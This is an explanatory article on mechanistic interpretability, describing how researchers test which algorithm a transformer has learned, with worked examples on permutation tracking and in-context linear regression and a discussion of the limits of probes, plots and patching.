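# Inferring a Transformer's Learned Algorithm from Its Layer Representations, and the Limits of Plots and Probes

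## Layer representations and what it means to implement an algorithm

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its developers choose the architecture and training procedure, and training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the output. Nobody writes down the algorithm that the weights carry out, so when a small transformer has learned to add numbers or fit a line to data, researchers have to find out empirically which method it uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by studying the network's internals.

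Researchers often try to infer a network's algorithm from its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer and each position of its input. They first propose a candidate algorithm, an explicit step-by-step procedure that the network might be running. They list its intermediates, the quantities the algorithm computes between input and answer, and work out its signature, the pattern that should appear across the layers if the guess is right. Then they measure the activations and look for that pattern. If they find it, they often conclude that the network has learned the algorithm.

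The guess can easily be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) gives the example of modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and then subtract the modulus if necessary. A small transformer instead learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

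### How a transformer turns tokens into layer representations

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols. A learned table called the embedding assigns each token a vector, and most designs also supply the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a learned matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for each possible next token.

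A layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It adds something to them. If h(l) is the vector at one position after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l),

where u(l) is the update that the next layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. There is one at every token position, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The stream does no processing of its own. It is a channel through which earlier layers pass results to later ones.

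Each update has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. The head scores how much position t should take from position s by computing the dot product of t's query with s's key and dividing it by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then forms the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at t. In GPT-type language models, a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so information flows only from left to right.

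The MLP comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original width. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

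Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the stream after any layer equals the original embedding plus every update so far, so the difference between two neighbouring layers is exactly what the later one contributed. (This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues fold into the neighbouring matrices for simplicity.) The architecture does not guarantee that each layer performs one step of a procedure. A step may take several layers, and a single layer may carry out several steps at different positions. A result also stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a quantity visible at layer 10 may have been added at layer 3.

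The individual coordinates of the residual stream also have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore usually study directions in the stream rather than individual coordinates.

Some recent large models depart from the plain additive form. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 lists "manifold-constrained hyper-connections" among the architectural changes. Sebastian Raschka explains that V4 keeps four parallel streams at each position. Each attention or MLP block takes a weighted sum of the streams as input, and its output goes back to all four in different proportions. A learned matrix also mixes the streams with one another. According to its announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 retrieves representations selectively from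 earlier depths instead of accumulating them uniformly. In models like these, subtracting one layer from the next no longer isolates a single contribution. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) released a small open multi-stream transformer for study and described the internal mechanisms of such models as unexplored. The classic reconstructions of learned algorithms come from single-stream networks.

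### The function and the algorithm

A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a procedure for computing that output from the input, and many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, every correct algorithm for adding 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 gives 31, but the intermediate values can differ.

| Procedure | Intermediates | Rounds, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 | 7 |
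| In pairs | 4, 5, 14, 8, then 9, 22 | 3 |
| All at once | none | 1 |

The third row covers a method that a transformer can use but a person adding by hand would not. A single attention head that puts equal weight on all eight positions outputs their average, and multiplying that by eight gives the total.

The numbers 8 and 14 occur in both of the first two rows, but 8 stands for a different quantity in each. In the left-to-right procedure it is the sum of the first three numbers, and in the pairwise procedure it is the sum of the last two. These sums are equal on this list, so this list alone can't distinguish them. If the opening 3 is changed to a 4, the first sum rises to 9 but the second stays at 8. An intermediate is therefore a quantity that varies with the input in a particular way, and finding one takes many inputs.

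The other feature is less obvious. Suppose the averaging head runs at every position, with the usual mask that hides later tokens. Position 4 then holds the average of the first four numbers, position 5 the average of the first five, and so on. Each average is a running total from the left-to-right procedure divided by how many numbers it covers, but it is a by-product of running the head at every position, and the network never computed it from the previous total. The two procedures would differ in when the totals appear, since left-to-right addition should produce them at successive layers and the averaging head produces them all in the same layer. Someone who looked only for the totals would find them and wrongly conclude that the network adds from left to right.

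The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated three levels for explaining an information-processing system. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in a notation such as decimal and follows a procedure such as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or a silicon chip. He, Achterberg and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to state which level each study's main claim belongs to.

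That advice is good but hard to follow, because researchers draw the lines between levels in different places. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the study of artificial neurons, circuits and activations at the implementation level, and infers algorithms mainly from behaviour such as systematic errors. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) limits the implementation level to the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them. It holds that there is essentially nothing left to learn about that level, and that research on activations should uncover the algorithm. On either view, "this transformer adds in pairs" is a claim at the algorithmic level, and the evidence for it comes from outside that level.

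Ayonrinde and Jaburi also name two standards that such a claim might meet. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. All three ways of adding eight numbers are behaviourally faithful, but at most one should be explanatorily faithful. Checking the match requires an alignment map, which someone has to supply, specifying which part of the activations represents which variable of the algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, similarly defines implementation as a correspondence between a program's steps and an algorithm's, and shows that one algorithm can be a more detailed version of another. For example, any program that finds a greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction also implements the version that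 takes remainders, but the reverse does not hold. Two descriptions of a network that differ only in this way can therefore both be correct.

### The measuring tools

A *principal component plot* shows activations projected onto the two or three directions in which they vary most. Researchers collect the activations at one layer over many inputs and plot them, usually colouring each point by some property of the input. The method is older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace it to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence.

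A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from frozen activations. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an analysis of a particle-physics classifier, uses the usual methods, ridge regression for continuous quantities and logistic regression for yes-or-no ones. The score for a continuous quantity is R² on held-out inputs, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

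*Ablation* means removing or blocking part of a network to see whether the network's behaviour depends on that part. Besides setting a component's output to zero, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two common versions. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output over a reference set, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input from the same task.

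*Activation patching* means replacing an activation with the one from another input and measuring how the output changes. The network runs once on each of the two inputs, then again on one of them with the chosen activation copied from the other.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The components may be whole attention heads and MLPs or smaller units within them. Researchers typically look for the smallest subset that reproduces the network's performance on a set of test inputs.

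### The chain of claims

The statement that a transformer runs a particular algorithm contains five smaller claims.

1. The network solves the task.
2. The algorithm's intermediates are present in its activations.
3. The network uses those intermediates to produce its answer.
4. It combines them as the algorithm prescribes.
5. No rival algorithm fits the evidence as well.

The evidence for the first claim is the model's behaviour, preferably on inputs unlike those in training, such as longer lists. A perfect score doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, since any correct algorithm would get one, but mistakes can be informative. Ku and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that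 counted one letter at a time would be unlikely to produce such a large gap.

Principal component plots and linear probes bear on the second claim by showing that some quantity correlates with the activations at some layer. For an algorithm with ordered steps, the quantities should also appear in the right places and order. It helps to compare the results with those from the same analysis of a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, such as an untrained network.

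The third claim needs a different type of evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability results using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, from lowest to highest: association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Results on one rung do not support claims on a higher one. A probe shows only association, while "the network uses this quantity" is at least a claim about intervention, so it needs ablation or patching. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They judged strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so the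 figure reflects wording more than false results.

Showing that an intermediate matters is weaker than showing that it plays the role the candidate algorithm assigns it. To test this fourth claim, researchers use the interchange intervention, a patch whose expected effect they compute beforehand by making the same swap in the candidate algorithm. In the eight-number example, they might replace the activation that seems to hold the sum of the first four numbers, 9, with one from another list where that sum is 20. If the network adds from left to right, its answer should change from 31 to 42. If an averaging head produced the answer, it should stay at 31, because the last position never used that running total.

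The fifth claim is the one a successful experiment is most likely to leave untested. A network that adds in pairs would also answer 42 after that swap, because both procedures compute the sum of the first four numbers. Of the two, only left-to-right addition computes the sum of the first three, which is 8. Replacing that 8 with 20 would make left-to-right addition give 43, while pairwise addition has no such sum to replace. Evidence bears on the fifth claim only where the candidate algorithms would give different results, so someone must first have thought of the rival algorithm.

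Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarize the general point as "Validation is not identification". A good validation score shows that an explanation is consistent with the network, but singling out one mechanism requires further assumptions, such as that a patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally idle. Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section stating such assumptions. Five of the ten offered a validation score as causal support without distinguishing validation from identification. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about the field at large. Their larger check of 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where one would not expect to find a section on assumptions.

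## Permutation tracking and the layer pattern each algorithm predicts

Researchers can compare rival algorithms by deriving a signature for each and checking a model's representations against them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for transformers that track objects as they change places. Their signatures are unusually precise because each one predicts which positions should hold which quantity at which layer.

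### The task

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Li and colleagues write one as a list of destinations, so 231 moves the first object to position 2, the second to position 3 and the third to position 1. The six permutations of three objects form the group S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5. The network reads a sequence of permutations a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on. After each a(t), it must output the state s(t), the single permutation equivalent to applying a(0) through a(t) in order.

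Permutations can be grouped in any way when multiplied, as long as their order stays the same. For example, one can multiply a(0)a(1)a(2)a(3) from left to right, or compute a(0)a(1) and a(2)a(3) separately and then combine them. Each permutation also has a parity, which is odd or even depending on the number of two-object swaps needed to build it. The parity of a state depends only on how many odd permutations have occurred, so it is much easier to compute than the state itself.

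Many state-tracking problems, such as simulating a finite automaton or evaluating a Boolean expression, reduce to composing permutations of five or more objects, so the task is less artificial than it looks.

### Prefix patching and probes

Li and colleagues' main causal test is prefix patching, a form of activation patching. They take two inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted", which differ only in the first permutation. They run the network on the corrupted input, but at one layer they overwrite the activations at every position from the start up to t with those from the clean run. They repeat this for each layer and each t, and score the result with the normalized logit difference:

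NLD = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

Here LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus the log-probability of the corrupted answer. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect. Since the inputs differ only at the start, the patch works only if it covers the position from which later layers read information about a(0). The scores therefore show how far that information has moved towards the last position by each layer.

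They also train two linear probes on the activation at position t in every layer, one to predict the state s(t) and one to predict only the state's parity.

### Four candidate algorithms

In this section, h(t, l) is the activation at position t after layer l, and layer 0 is the embedding. Three of the candidate algorithms come from earlier theory, much of it in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). *Shortcuts* showed how a transformer can imitate a step-by-step process with far fewer layers than steps.

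In the *sequential* algorithm, the network multiplies permutations one at a time. Position t holds a(t) until layer t, when it takes s(t−1) from position t−1 and multiplies it by a(t), so h(t, t) = s(t). After l layers, only the first l positions hold their states. State-probe accuracy should therefore rise linearly with depth, and the prefix that a patch must cover should grow by one position per layer.

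In the *parallel* algorithm, the network computes every state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. This is possible in S3 because every member is a rotation of the three objects, with or without one fixed swap. A network can count the swaps so far to get the parity, then add up the rotations modulo 3, counting a rotation backwards if an odd number of swaps precedes it. It can compute each sum for all positions at once, so both probes should reach perfect accuracy within a few layers. In the patching scores, restoring a short prefix should be enough until the computation finishes. After that, restoring a prefix that leaves out the last position should have no effect. Li and colleagues do not consider this algorithm a candidate for S5, where they take the required depth to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

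*Associative.* The network combines neighbouring blocks, and the blocks double in length at each layer:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

After l layers, position t holds the product of the last 2^l permutations, or the product of all permutations so far, s(t), if there are at most 2^l. The state probe's accuracy and the length of the necessary prefix should both double with each layer.

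In the *parity-associative* algorithm, the activation has two parts. One holds the parity of the state, which the network computes in a few early layers by the parallel method. The other holds the "parity complement", the remaining information needed to identify the state, which the network builds up by doubling. The parity probe should reach 100% early while the state probe climbs exponentially.

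An example with eight permutations in S3 shows how the sequential and associative candidates differ. The permutations at positions 0 to 7 are 213, 231, 132, 321, 231, 213, 312 and 132, and their product is 321.

| After layer | Sequential: position 7 holds | Sequential: prefix needed | Associative: position 7 holds | Associative: prefix needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 1 | 132 | 1 |
| 1 | 132 | 2 | 213, product of the last two | 2 |
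| 2 | 132 | 3 | 231, product of the last four | 4 |
| 3 | 132 | 4 | 321, product of all eight | 8 |
| 7 | 321 | 8 | 321 | 8 |

The associative algorithm has the full product after three layers, while the sequential algorithm needs seven. The associative prefix lengths follow from how a(0) moves between positions. Position 1 fetches a(0) from position 0 in layer 1, position 3 fetches a(0)a(1) from position 1 in layer 2, and position 7 fetches the product of the first four from position 3 in layer 3. The prefix lengths also equal the number of positions, out of eight, where a perfect probe could read the state. At position 7, the associative intermediates 213 and 231 are the combined effects of the last two and last four moves, regardless of the moves before them, rather than earlier states of the objects.

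The parity-associative algorithm would compute early on that the list contains five odd permutations, so the answer must be 132, 213 or 321. Its patching signature depends on the pair of inputs. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the scores should look like those of the associative algorithm. If the parities differ, restoring earlier positions can't correct the last position once it has computed the wrong parity, so the scores should look more like the parallel pattern. Averaging over both types of pair should produce a middle region with scores of about one half.

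### Two groups of models

Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and S5 and used 90% for training and 10% for analysis. Their main model was Pythia-160M, a small open language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further for 20 passes through the data to predict the state after every permutation.

In the patching results, some models matched the associative signature and others the parity-associative one, on both S3 and S5. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different signatures. None of the models showed the sequential or the fully parallel signature.

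Probing divided the models into the same two groups. State-probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth in both. In the parity-associative models, the parity was readable from early layers, and at about layer 2 a state probe on S3 put a probability of one third on the right answer, as expected if only the parity is known. In the associative models, the parity probe failed at every layer before the last, and in some models at the last layer too. This doesn't mean the parity information is missing, since those models get the state right and the state determines the parity. A linear probe can tell six clusters of points apart even when no flat boundary separates the three even ones from the three odd ones.

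Several other measurements also separated the groups:

- **Length.** Models were almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded where accuracy fell below 98%. In associative models the cutoffs for the state and for its parity coincided. In parity-associative models the parity stayed correct at lengths where the state was already wrong.
- **Attention.** Parity-associative models had "parity heads" in their early layers, which attended mainly to odd permutations. The strongest one on S3 favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, and the strongest on S5 at 84%. No head in the associative models scored above 6%.
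- **Training.** Parity-associative models first learned the parity over all 100 positions and only then the states. Associative models improved on both together.

Deleting the activation at a single position, instead of restoring a prefix, gave consistent results. Almost every position mattered in early layers, and the important ones were further and further apart in deeper layers. When Li and colleagues kept only the strongest attention links in the associative models, these also formed a tree-like pattern, but with redundant and crossing branches. They suspect that several trees overlap, so even the better match is less exact than the formula.

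In the final layers of parity-associative models trained on S3, the six states lie at the corners of a triangular prism. The three even states form one triangular end and the three odd states form the other, and each of the three lengthwise edges joins an even state to an odd one. Which states were paired varied from model to model. The prism doesn't show that a model learned the parity-associative algorithm, because the parallel algorithm also describes a state by a parity and a three-way count and would produce the same shape. Only the evidence about depth rules out the parallel algorithm. The geometry was less tidy on S5, where a projection of one model showed four clusters that reflected which object had ended up in the first position, with many different states overlapping.

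### Which mechanism a model learns

Pythia models pretrained on text usually learned the associative mechanism, while those trained from random weights usually learned the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two with or without pretraining, and model size made little difference. Li and colleagues report that models that learn the associative mechanism tend to converge faster and generalize better to long sequences.

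Intermediate training could change which mechanism a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative mechanism, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents of S3 symbols, in which some symbols tended to occur together, always learned the associative mechanism. Documents of random symbols had no effect, so the extra training alone does not explain the change. A curriculum of increasing lengths had no clear effect either, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative mechanism and three learned the parity-associative one.

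For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified each model by its accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching signatures to emerge. The proportions therefore depend on how reliably this early accuracy identifies a model's mechanism. It is still largely unknown why training leads to one mechanism or another. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), a theoretical study of the same task, leaves open when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or parallel composition.

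### What the signatures establish

There is strong evidence that the models fall into two groups. Patching, probes, errors at long lengths and attention patterns could each be misleading, but it is unlikely that they would all sort the same models into the same groups by mistake. It is less certain that each group runs the algorithm it is named after. Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" and say the real mechanism is probably more complex. Belinda Li made a stronger claim in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), saying that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The experiments better support the paper's more cautious wording.

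Of the rejected candidates, the sequential algorithm was unlikely from the start. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a transformer that updates a state one position at a time needs at least t layers to hold the state at position t. Pythia-160M has 12 layers (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*), so it could track at most 13 permutations this way, whereas doubling would cover all 100 in seven layers. The measurements are more useful as evidence against a looser sequential method that advances through nine permutations per layer. That method would fit into 12 layers, but its probe curve should be nearly straight, and the observed curves bend upwards.

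The signatures are worse at distinguishing the associative algorithm from similar ones. A network that merged blocks of uneven length, or several overlapping sets of blocks, would also show roughly exponential curves. The parity-associative algorithm is also incompletely specified. Li and colleagues deliberately leave open how the network combines two parity complements, and suspect that it uses something brittle, perhaps memorization. They also know of no earlier proposal for this algorithm and present it as useful for understanding real models, so they may well have formulated it after seeing some of the results, which would make its signature weaker evidence than one derived beforehand.

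Another reason not to rely on the probe curves alone is that they depend on how easy the chosen quantity is to read, as well as on the algorithm. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on parity, on S3 and on the nesting depth of brackets. In all three tasks, each token updates a running state. The state became readable gradually across the layers on parity and S3, but nesting depth was fully readable from the first layer. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so any activation that contains those two counts also contains the depth.

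Prefix patching is better evidence because it shows that the network uses the information, though patching has general faults. Its main limitation here is that the two inputs differ only in the first permutation, so for the associative algorithm a patch can only restore the clean answer or fail to. An interchange intervention would be a stricter test. In the eight-permutation example, the associative algorithm should hold the product of the last four permutations, 231, at position 7 after layer 2. Replacing it with 312 from another sequence would change the algorithm's answer from 321 to 132. The sequential algorithm never computes this product, so the same replacement isn't possible there.

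Li and colleagues came closest to such a test with the parity-associative models. When they patched the middle region for pairs of opposite parity, the models gave answers with the wrong parity, as the candidate algorithm predicts. This seems to me the strongest evidence for that mechanism, since few other algorithms would predict that mistake.

### Other groups and ordinary language

Later work suggests that parity is one case of a more general shortcut. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 100 elements from many groups. These models tracked the exact state only for a short stretch. After that, their accuracy settled at a fixed level above chance that depended on the group.

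The group A4, the 12 even permutations of four objects, shows why. Every state in A4 is even, so parity can't distinguish them. But the 12 states fall into three classes of four, and knowing which permutations occurred, without their order, is enough to determine the class. From position 17 onwards, one model identified the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time, about what it would score by guessing among the four members of the class. In S5 the corresponding classes are the 60 even and 60 odd permutations, and models that got the parity right found the exact state about one time in 60. A5 has no such classes, and accuracy there stayed at chance. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more elements, the class is all that a model can always recover about the product without using the order.

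Their small transformers were much worse at exact tracking than Li and colleagues' Pythia models. One run on permutations of four objects reached only nine steps after five million training updates. The results therefore explain the order-free part of the parity-associative mechanism better than the associative part.

Zhang and Li also performed the stricter type of swap, though on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. They studied six networks at a stage in training when each could narrow the state down to a class of three possible states. They copied only the directions that distinguished the classes from one sequence (the donor) into another (the recipient). There were three such directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions matched the donor's class as updated by the recipient's remaining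 inputs.

Models that track objects described in ordinary language may work quite differently. Li and colleagues found preliminary signs of their two mechanisms when they phrased the permutations as instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", but they still trained the models on the task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models that had not been trained on the task. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, then described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with a question about what one box contained.

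Tang and colleagues also wrote down rival hypotheses and the probe results that each predicted. If CodeLlama-13B updated all the boxes as it read, a probe at the last token should be able to locate every object. For objects mentioned in the prompt, such probes scored below 30% (chance was about 12%), while probes for whether an object was in the queried box scored nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). If the model instead applied the changes one by one across its layers, the box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they did not. The model appeared to gather the relevant information in parallel once the question specified the box.

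Tang and colleagues suspect that the explicit names explain the difference from the permutation results, since a model can look up "the peach" in the text but has no such label for an intermediate arrangement. They also found that the model handles a removal by marking the object as gone from every box, not just one. This predicts that if the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, the model would wrongly leave it out of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such cases and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

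## Comparing layers with the steps of a numerical method

Many numerical methods start from a rough estimate and improve it by repeating the same update. A transformer applies similar layers one after another, so researchers have proposed that each layer carries out one or more steps of such a method. The signature here is the speed at which the estimate improves, whereas in permutation tracking it was the predicted location of each piece of information at each layer. Most of the evidence comes from linear regression.

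### In-context linear regression

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In the regression version, each input is a list of pairs (x, y) followed by a new x, and the model has to predict y for the new x. Every x is a vector of d numbers, and y = w·x for a hidden weight vector w that differs between lists.

The standard solution is least squares. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the x vectors, let y be the vector of answers, and let S = XᵀX and b = Xᵀy. The least-squares estimate is w = S⁻¹b. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer trained on this task with d = 20 came close to least squares. Least squares has no error with 20 or more examples. The transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

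In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) looked for the intermediate quantities behind such predictions by fitting probes at every layer of a trained network to recover b and the least-squares weights. The vector b became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. They also trained a control network on lists that all shared one fixed w, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. The probes recovered b much less well from that network.

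Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary. Small two-layer networks worked better as probes than linear models, so the transformer did not store the quantities in the simple linear form that the proposed algorithms use. A more flexible probe can also do part of the computation itself.

They also compared the predictions of networks of different depths. A one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and those with eight or more layers matched least squares. Each network was trained separately, so the result doesn't show that one deep network passes through these stages from layer to layer.

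### Two update rules

Gradient descent starts from w(0) = 0 and repeats

w(k+1) = w(k) − η(S w(k) − b),

where η is a fixed step size. Iterative Newton improves an estimate M of the inverse of S and multiplies it by b to get the weights:

M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k) S M(k), with w(k) = M(k) b.

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly gradient descent converges. Suppose the list contains two pairs, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = −1 with y = −3. Then S = 2 and b = 6, so the right weight is b/S = 3. With η = 0.2, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηS = 0.6. Starting from a weight of zero, the error after n steps is therefore 0.6ⁿ of the right weight.

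If Newton's method starts from M = 0.2, its first estimate is also 1.2, with a relative error of 0.6. The update rule gives 1 − S M(k+1) = (1 − S M(k))², so each step squares the relative error, which is 0.6^(2^k) after k steps.

| Gradient steps | Newton steps | Estimated weight | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.61 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.95 | 0.017 |

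Three Newton steps give the same estimate as eight gradient descent steps, and ten would match 1,024. Because gradient descent also reaches every Newton estimate here, the estimate at a single layer would not show which method produced it. Only how quickly the estimates progress from layer to layer could distinguish the two methods.

With more dimensions, gradient descent is also slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size that is safe for the widest direction is too small for the narrowest. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S. Newton's method needs a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

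### Matching layers to steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference in pace to compare the two methods with a 12-layer transformer. The inputs had 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. The comparison had four steps:

1. Freeze the network and retrain its final linear readout separately at each layer, so that every layer yields a prediction.
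2. Run gradient descent and Newton's method on the same lists and record their predictions after every step.
3. Put the prediction errors over a list into one vector for the layer and another for the algorithm, and average the cosine similarity of the two vectors over many lists.
4. For each layer, find the number of algorithm steps that gives the highest similarity.

The best-matching number of Newton steps rose linearly between layers 3 and 9, by about three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient steps rose exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The trend stopped in the last few layers because the network and the algorithms had all nearly reached the least-squares answer. When Fu and colleagues raised the condition number of the input distribution to 100, the network still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps, while gradient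 descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

The similarity scores alone would have been weak evidence, because in one comparison the transformer scored 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent. The argument depends on how the best-matching step changes with depth.

### Why a matching curve doesn't identify the algorithm

Fu and colleagues found the same straight line when they replaced Newton's method with BFGS, which also converges faster than gradient descent. They therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that corrects for the differences between directions. This kind of match identifies only a rate of convergence, which many algorithms can share.

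The network's convergence rate may not match that of any textbook method. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared small transformers with a family of Newton-like methods. Ordinary Newton, the second-order method, squares the error at each step, the third-order method cubes it, and so on. The transformers used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and their predictions fell between those of the second- and third-order methods. Giannou and colleagues explain this by comparing the matrix powers each can reach. One linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so two layers can reach the ninth power of a matrix. Two steps of ordinary Newton reach the seventh, and two steps of the third-order method reach the seventeenth.

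Researchers can disagree about what to call an update rule even when they know what it is. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear-attention transformers to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression. They then derived the update rule from the weights instead of comparing predictions. One head per layer was enough, and its weight matrices were so close to diagonal that three numbers described each layer. The rule reproduced the activations at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006, which is much stronger evidence for the rule than a similar error curve would be.

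At each layer, this rule takes a gradient-like step on the prediction and rescales the data so that its spread is more equal across directions. Other researchers had described the same rule for the single-output case in 2023, calling it GD++ and interpreting it as a form of gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues prove that it converges at a second-order rate and relate it to Newton's method, so the disagreement over "gradient descent or Newton" is partly about what to call the same rule.

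Late layers are especially uninformative about which algorithm a network has learned, because every correct solver ends at the same answer. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a layer-by-layer comparison on kernel ridge regression, which fits curves instead of straight lines. The weights implied by the network's predictions came steadily closer to the exact solution with depth, while networks with random weights stayed near zero similarity at every layer, so the progress clearly came from training. But Yan and colleagues also compared the network with five classical solvers, and deeper layers generally matched later steps of all five, with similar scores for each solver in the late layers.

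The retrained readouts add another uncertainty, because a middle layer might hold only the quantities needed to compute an estimate, which the readout then combines into a prediction that the network never forms there. An intervention could help settle this. If the running estimate in the one-dimensional example were changed from 1.92 to 2.5, gradient descent would continue from the new value and reach 2.7 at the next step. The change would not affect the next estimate from Newton's method, which computes each estimate from M rather than from the previous estimate. Fu and colleagues compared predictions but did not test this kind of intervention.

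### Why a construction is not evidence about training

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run k steps of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. The first three layers set up the starting matrix, each of the next k layers performs one update, and the last five turn the result into a prediction. They prove this by constructing suitable weights. This removes one objection to the Newton account, that a network of reasonable depth couldn't run the method, but it doesn't show that training finds those weights.

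The trained network probably does not use this construction, even if it runs something like Newton's method. A 12-layer network built this way would have room for only four Newton steps, but the trained network's predictions matched those of about 21 steps. The construction also leaves the y values untouched until its last five layers, so a linear readout from an earlier layer could not predict anything useful, yet the trained network's predictions improved throughout its middle layers.

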